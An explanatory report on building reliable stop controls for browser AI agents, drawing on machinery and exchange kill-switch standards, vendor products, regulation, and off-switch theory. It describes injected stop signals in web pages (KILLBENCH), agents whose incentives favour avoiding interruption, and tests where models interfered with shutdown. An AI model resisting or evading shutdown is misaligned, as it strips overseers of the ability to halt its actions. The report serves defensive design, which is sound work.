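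Cutting the power at once is the safest way to stop many machines, but not all. A heavy grinding wheel can keep spinning for minutes after its motor loses power, because the motor can no longer brake it. A lifting magnet that loses power drops its load. A category 1 stop is safer for machines like these, provided the braking electronics still work. In case they fail, some motor drives cut the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the motor has stopped.

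Pressing Cancel on Chrome's warning bar resembles category 0 because it closes the control channel even if the agent is holding down a mouse button. A stop that releases held keys and buttons before it detaches resembles category 1, and its half-second limit serves the same purpose as the delay in the motor drive. Pause resembles category 2.

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows stop categories 0 and 1 but not category 2, because category 2 leaves the machine powered and it could move again if something fails. By that standard, a browser product that offers only Pause has no emergency stop.

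An emergency stop button stays engaged after someone presses it. Under IEC 60204-1, a person has to reset it by hand at the same place, and the reset must not restart the machine by itself, only allow a restart. If people have pressed several buttons, the machine can't start until someone has reset them all. Whoever resets a button may not see a colleague with an arm inside the machine, clearing the jam that prompted the stop.

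A browser agent needs the same rule if its user can control it from two devices. Suppose the user presses stop at their desk, starts to correct the expense claim, and later dismisses a "task stopped" notice on their phone. If dismissing the notice restarted the agent, the agent could start typing into the half-corrected claim.

The 2015 edition of ISO 13850 also requires designers to decide how much of the machinery each button stops and to make this clear to its users. A Stop button in Chrome's side panel would meet this requirement poorly if it left Gemini Spark running in a remote browser.

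Machinery standards are less helpful about what should happen after the halt. An emergency stop leaves a half-cut part in its clamp for the operator to finish or scrap, and it is sensible to treat tab A the same way. But a machine is normally safe once it stops, whereas the running example stays dangerous after the agent stops because the outside application keeps reading the mailbox. ISO 13850 also treats the emergency stop as a backup to guards and other protection. In the example, the equivalent of a guard would have been requiring confirmation before the agent approved the consent page.

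### Withdrawing open orders on an exchange

An exchange's kill switch blocks new orders from a firm and cancels its open orders, which are instructions to buy or sell that haven't yet traded. Cancelling them is necessary because they stay in the exchange's order book and can trade at any moment, even if the faulty program that sent them has crashed or been switched off.

An EU rule for algorithmic trading, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, similarly requires firms themselves to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue they are connected to. They must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, because otherwise they couldn't cancel one algorithm's orders and keep the rest.

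*Cancel-on-disconnect* does part of this without anyone pressing a button. The firm's computer and the exchange send each other short messages at regular intervals, and if the firm's messages stop arriving, the exchange cancels the firm's open orders. Many venues make this optional, and some exempt orders that the firm has marked to stay open until cancelled. A firm might decline it because a brief network fault could leave it exposed, for example by cancelling an order to sell something else as a hedge for shares it has just bought.

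None of these controls reverses a completed trade. If a firm presses the kill switch with 1,000 open orders and ten of them trade before the cancellations take effect, the firm owns whatever those ten orders bought and has to sell it in the ordinary way.

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 when it was slow to stop a faulty trading system. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the company, the system sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, leaving Knight with billions of dollars' worth of positions it didn't want. The fault came from one of eight servers, which was still running old code. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then developed the same fault. This is a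 good argument for stopping a browser agent, like a trading system, before trying to repair it.

Restarting can also require someone else's agreement. On Nasdaq's options exchanges, a firm that has used the kill switch can't send new orders until it asks the exchange to let it back in.

A few actions on the web, like open orders, can still be cancelled after they are submitted. Gmail can hold a sent message for up to 30 seconds so the sender can undo it, and a shop may accept cancellations until it packs the parcel. If the agent had sent the email in tab B ten seconds before the stop, the user might still be able to undo it. A stop panel could list such actions at the top, starting with the one that has the least time left to cancel.

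Automatically withdrawing an agent's submissions would be a mistake. A firm can quickly resend a cancelled exchange order and usually loses little, but a user may have wanted an email to go out, or may not get the same hotel room at the same price again. Websites also have no common command for cancelling everything that one agent has submitted, and they usually can't tell the agent's requests from the user's. The browser could at least keep a list of the agent's submissions, similar to the labels on a firm's orders.

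### Kill switches for a company's agents

CrowdStrike, a US security company, introduced an "AI Kill Switch" on November 3, 2026, The Indian Express reported. The switch is part of Falcon Guardian, the company's platform for monitoring the AI agents inside an organization, and is triggered by an authorized administrator. According to DQ Channels, it can stop a running agent, keep the agent from launching again on one or more chosen computers, and cut off its access to the company network. The switch also records each step.

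According to the same article, CrowdStrike's software at launch stopped a running agent "at the Gateway", presumably a checkpoint that the agent's requests pass through. CrowdStrike planned to add a way to end the agent on the computer itself next. Yet CrowdStrike (2026) advertises "the power to terminate rogue agents at the root", and Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* repeats the company's claim that a defender can terminate an agent where it runs. A buyer should test that claim the way ConnectOnion's developers did, by checking whether the agent's process still exists after the stop.

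Such a product has trouble stopping an agent in the user's own Chrome, because when the agent clicks "Pay", Chrome sends the request, not the agent program. Blocking the agent program's network access would cut it off from a model on a remote server, but a script it had already received could keep clicking, and Chrome would keep sending the resulting requests. Blocking Chrome as well would stop those requests, but it would also keep the mail service from saving the user's draft and the shop's reply from reaching tab C. Ending the agent's process has a similar drawback if the agent is part of the browser. A company-wide control would do better to tell Chrome to end the agent run than to block or shut down the whole browser.

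JetStream Security, a smaller vendor, sells a product that shuts down one agent by revoking its access and leaves other agents running, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*. To decide which access to revoke, the product combines the agent's identity with the person who started the action, the person accountable for the agent, and an estimate of what the agent was trying to do. JetStream calls the shutdown reversible, but this can only mean that the agent can be given its access back, because restoring access does not undo a payment the agent has already made.

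This method, like Okta's procedure for disabling an agent's identity, works only if the agent has its own permissions. An agent that uses the cookies in its user's browser has no permissions of its own on most websites, so revoking its company identity might leave it signed in to a shopping site.

Both products also depend on someone knowing which agent to stop. Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". In his view, the hard part is identifying the right agent in time and proving afterwards what it did. CrowdStrike promises "complete visibility" of agents through Falcon Guardian, but this is the vendor's own claim.

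The objection is weaker for a single user, who usually knows which agent is working in their browser. They may still notice the problem too late, or stop the wrong task if several are running. A stop panel that names each task and the tabs it is using would help more with this than a faster kill switch.

According to Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is to pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Half an hour is far too long when a browser agent may be about to pay for something, but under this rule an unanswered alert still leads to a pause. A browser could use the same default but pause the run as soon as a monitor raises a serious alarm, then keep it paused until the user answers.

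IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks who should press the button when an agent is built into software a company uses, the vendor or the company's own head of IT. The easiest answer is to let the user, the company and the vendor each stop the agent. Disagreements matter more when restarting it. If an administrator stopped the agent because of an attack, a user who doesn't know about the attack shouldn't be able to restart the agent. The rule for machines with several emergency stop buttons works well here too. The agent stays stopped until everyone who stopped it agrees to a restart.

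### Asking an agent to stop from inside a web page

A website owner can't press stop in a visitor's browser, but they can instruct an agent to stop through text in their pages. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) presents KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures how well this works on agents with harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data or spreading misinformation.

KILLBENCH contains 550 malicious instructions across eight kinds of task. It places a stop signal in the second page of each run and ensures that any agent that reaches that page reads the signal. It measures only whether agents obey, so its results are an upper limit on how well the signals would work on real websites, where an agent may never visit the page or may drop the text.

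The main score leaves out runs in which the agent refuses the harmful task before it sees the signal. In the remaining runs, a halt counts only if the agent stops as soon as it sees the signal and before it takes any harmful action. If an agent refuses 40 of 100 tasks on its own and halts at the signal in 30 of the other 60, its score is 30/60, or 50%.

Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of signal:

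| Signal | Average score on malicious tasks |
|---|---|
| Hidden text refined by an automated search | 47.1% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% |
| Notice citing computer-misuse and other laws | 22.6% |
| Character string optimized against another model | 3.7% |

Results varied widely between models. The stop rate reached 98% for the best combination of model, agent type and signal, but across all signals it averaged 46% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Gemma4. The legal notice stopped a model stripped of its safety training in 0.16% of runs. Operators can also make an agent more resistant by instructing it to ignore such signals. With that instruction, the refined text stopped Grok 4.3 in 31% of all runs, down from 71%. The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences, such as the one between the top two signals, mean little.

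The signals also stopped agents doing harmless tasks. Of 250 such tasks, GPT-5.2 completed 79% without a signal, 22% with the refined text, 1.6% with the legal notice and 0.8% with the handwritten command. Lee and colleagues divide the drop in success on harmless tasks by the share of malicious runs stopped. For the refined text, this ratio is (78.66 − 22.00)/49.96, or about 1.13, so success on harmless tasks fell by about 1.13 percentage points for each percentage point of malicious runs stopped.

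Because these signals work like prompt injections, a developer who teaches an agent to ignore hostile instructions in web pages will probably make it ignore stop signals too. If an agent did obey them, any page could halt it halfway through the expense claim, so a browser should never treat text in a page as its user's stop command.

Lee and colleagues see the signals as a stopgap until websites have an authenticated channel for telling agents which limits to respect. In the meantime, website owners can stop agents more reliably through controls in their own systems. A shop can refuse a payment, and a mail service can refuse to create a grant, whatever the model does next. KILLBENCH doesn't test such controls, but in Hossen's experiment a check at the service blocked every unauthorized request.

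### What laws and official guidance ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, comes closest to describing a stop control. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The people overseeing such a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The article separately covers overriding or reversing the system's output, so the law treats stopping and undoing as different abilities.

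The Act doesn't define a safe state. For an agent filling in a form, it could mean a half-finished form left as it is, a blank form, or one that nobody can submit until a person has checked it. Most agents that shop or file expenses aren't high-risk in any case, though one that screens job applicants through a browser could be.

The Act's safe-halt duty is not yet in force, although JetStream's announcement, which Help Net Security covered, treats it as if it were. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

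The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require some AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing answers, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down. It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

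After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures, in proportion to the danger. These incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and an AI system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The company would have to preserve the model and its activity records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would verify this independently through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. Ignoring an order could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

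A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary made no decision within five days. The bill gives no procedure for restarting a system once the danger has passed, but it calls for the Secretary to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

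The U.S. House of Representatives received the bill on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9917. Ted Lieu, one of its two sponsors, was still urging Congress to pass it on August 6 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). IT Brew described it as a proposal after late September.

If the Secretary ordered a company to stop a model from answering, every browser agent that relied on it would lose its model mid-task. The agent programs would still have open control channels and might still be working through queued clicks. A browser agent should treat the loss of its model as a stop. If it waits for an answer instead, it may resume hours later on a page the user has since changed. The bill also separates the company's confirmation from the government's check. A stop panel could use the same separation, since it shouldn't rely on the agent's own report.

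Two other American efforts are less specific. IT Brew mentions a Senate bill, announced in September, that proposes an "emergency button" for AI systems, but doesn't explain how it would work. That same month, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order setting up an expert panel on AI safety. According to The Indian Express, the panel has to consider a kill switch for advanced systems, though that doesn't oblige any browser vendor to build one. Gulf News adds that the panel's recommendations should cover independent checks of whether such shutoffs work.

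The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) offers more practical advice, though it isn't binding. The agency published this interim advice on August 20, 2026, and will eventually replace it with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes the agency as telling organizations that they should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent. Stopping the agent's process may not be enough, so the NCSC also wants controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its connection to the model.

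The NCSC includes OAuth grants and signed-in sessions in an agent's "blast radius", meaning everything a malfunction could affect. It recommends a separate identity for each agent and credentials that last as short a time as possible. This advice fits the mailbox in the running example better than the network controls do, since cutting the agent off from the network wouldn't affect the outside application.

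According to a Gulf News opinion piece that draws on the NCSC's advice, organizations should agree before an incident on who can stop an agent and who can approve a restart. Staff should first check which transactions are unfinished and whether scheduled work is still active. Someone using an agent at home does all of this alone, so the browser has to supply the checklist that a company would have written.

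### Two results about agents that can accept a stop

All the engineering designs above except the website signals are meant to stop an agent whether or not it cooperates. Two theoretical papers instead examine the agent's incentives.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, describes a robot considering an action worth *U* to a person, where switching off is worth 0. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

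If the robot acts at once, it expects E[*U*], the average of *U* over its belief. If it waits, a rational person lets the action go ahead when *U* is positive and switches the robot off when *U* is negative, so the robot expects E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is never worse than acting or switching off:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Waiting is strictly better when the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*. Suppose it estimates that a purchase has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. On average, acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4, while waiting is worth 8 because the person blocks the bad purchase.

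The result weakens if the person makes mistakes. If they decide wrongly with probability *q*, waiting is worth 8(1 − *q*) − 4*q*, or 8 − 12*q*, which is more than 4 only when *q* is below one third. A robot that is certain the purchase is worth 10 gains nothing from waiting, and if the person might make a mistake, it does better by acting at once.

The proof assumes that the robot wants only what is good for the person and that the person knows more about *U* than the robot does. Neither assumption is safe for a browser agent, whose user may have spent the past minute reading email instead of watching it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) shows that even when the person is perfectly rational, a robot with information the person lacks can sometimes do better by avoiding the switch. Showing the amount and the seller beside the stop button makes the user's decision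 more reliable, but it gives the agent a reason to wait for that decision only if the agent has the goals the proof assumes.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) instead ask whether an agent that learns from rewards will learn to avoid interruptions. In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying earns more reward, but when it rains, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside. If the robot counts the lost reward against going outside, it will learn to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted it out of the rain.

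Whether interruptions teach an agent to avoid the steps that lead to them depends on its learning rule. Some rules estimate the value of a step from what the agent did next, while Q-learning uses the best action it could have taken next. Suppose a step earns no reward itself, later rewards aren't discounted, and the best next action is worth 10, but interruptions reduce the result to 0 half the time. The first kind of rule gives the step a value of about 5, while Q-learning gives it 10, so the interruptions don't teach a Q-learning agent to avoid it.

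Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if its learned behavior approaches what would be best without interruptions. They prove that Q-learning has this property in environments with a finite number of states, and show how to modify Sarsa, another learning rule, so that it does too. They also extend the idea to an idealized agent that no computer could run. The proofs for the two learning rules require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions can become increasingly likely but never certain. The proofs also assume that an interruption works when someone triggers it, so they cover what the agent learns from being stopped but not whether it can prevent the stop from working.

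This matters more for training a browser agent than for operating one. A user's stop normally doesn't retrain the model during the run, but a vendor might later train a new model on records of many runs. If the vendor scores every stopped run as a failure, training will favor agents that don't get stopped, including any that finish a purchase before the user can react. A vendor could reduce this risk by not penalizing a run for reward it lost because of the stop, while still penalizing the mistake that prompted the stop.

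Neither paper guarantees anything about the language models in current browser agents. In controlled tests, some models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. So even if vendors train agents to accept interruptions, the browser itself still has to enforce the stop, in code the agent can't change.
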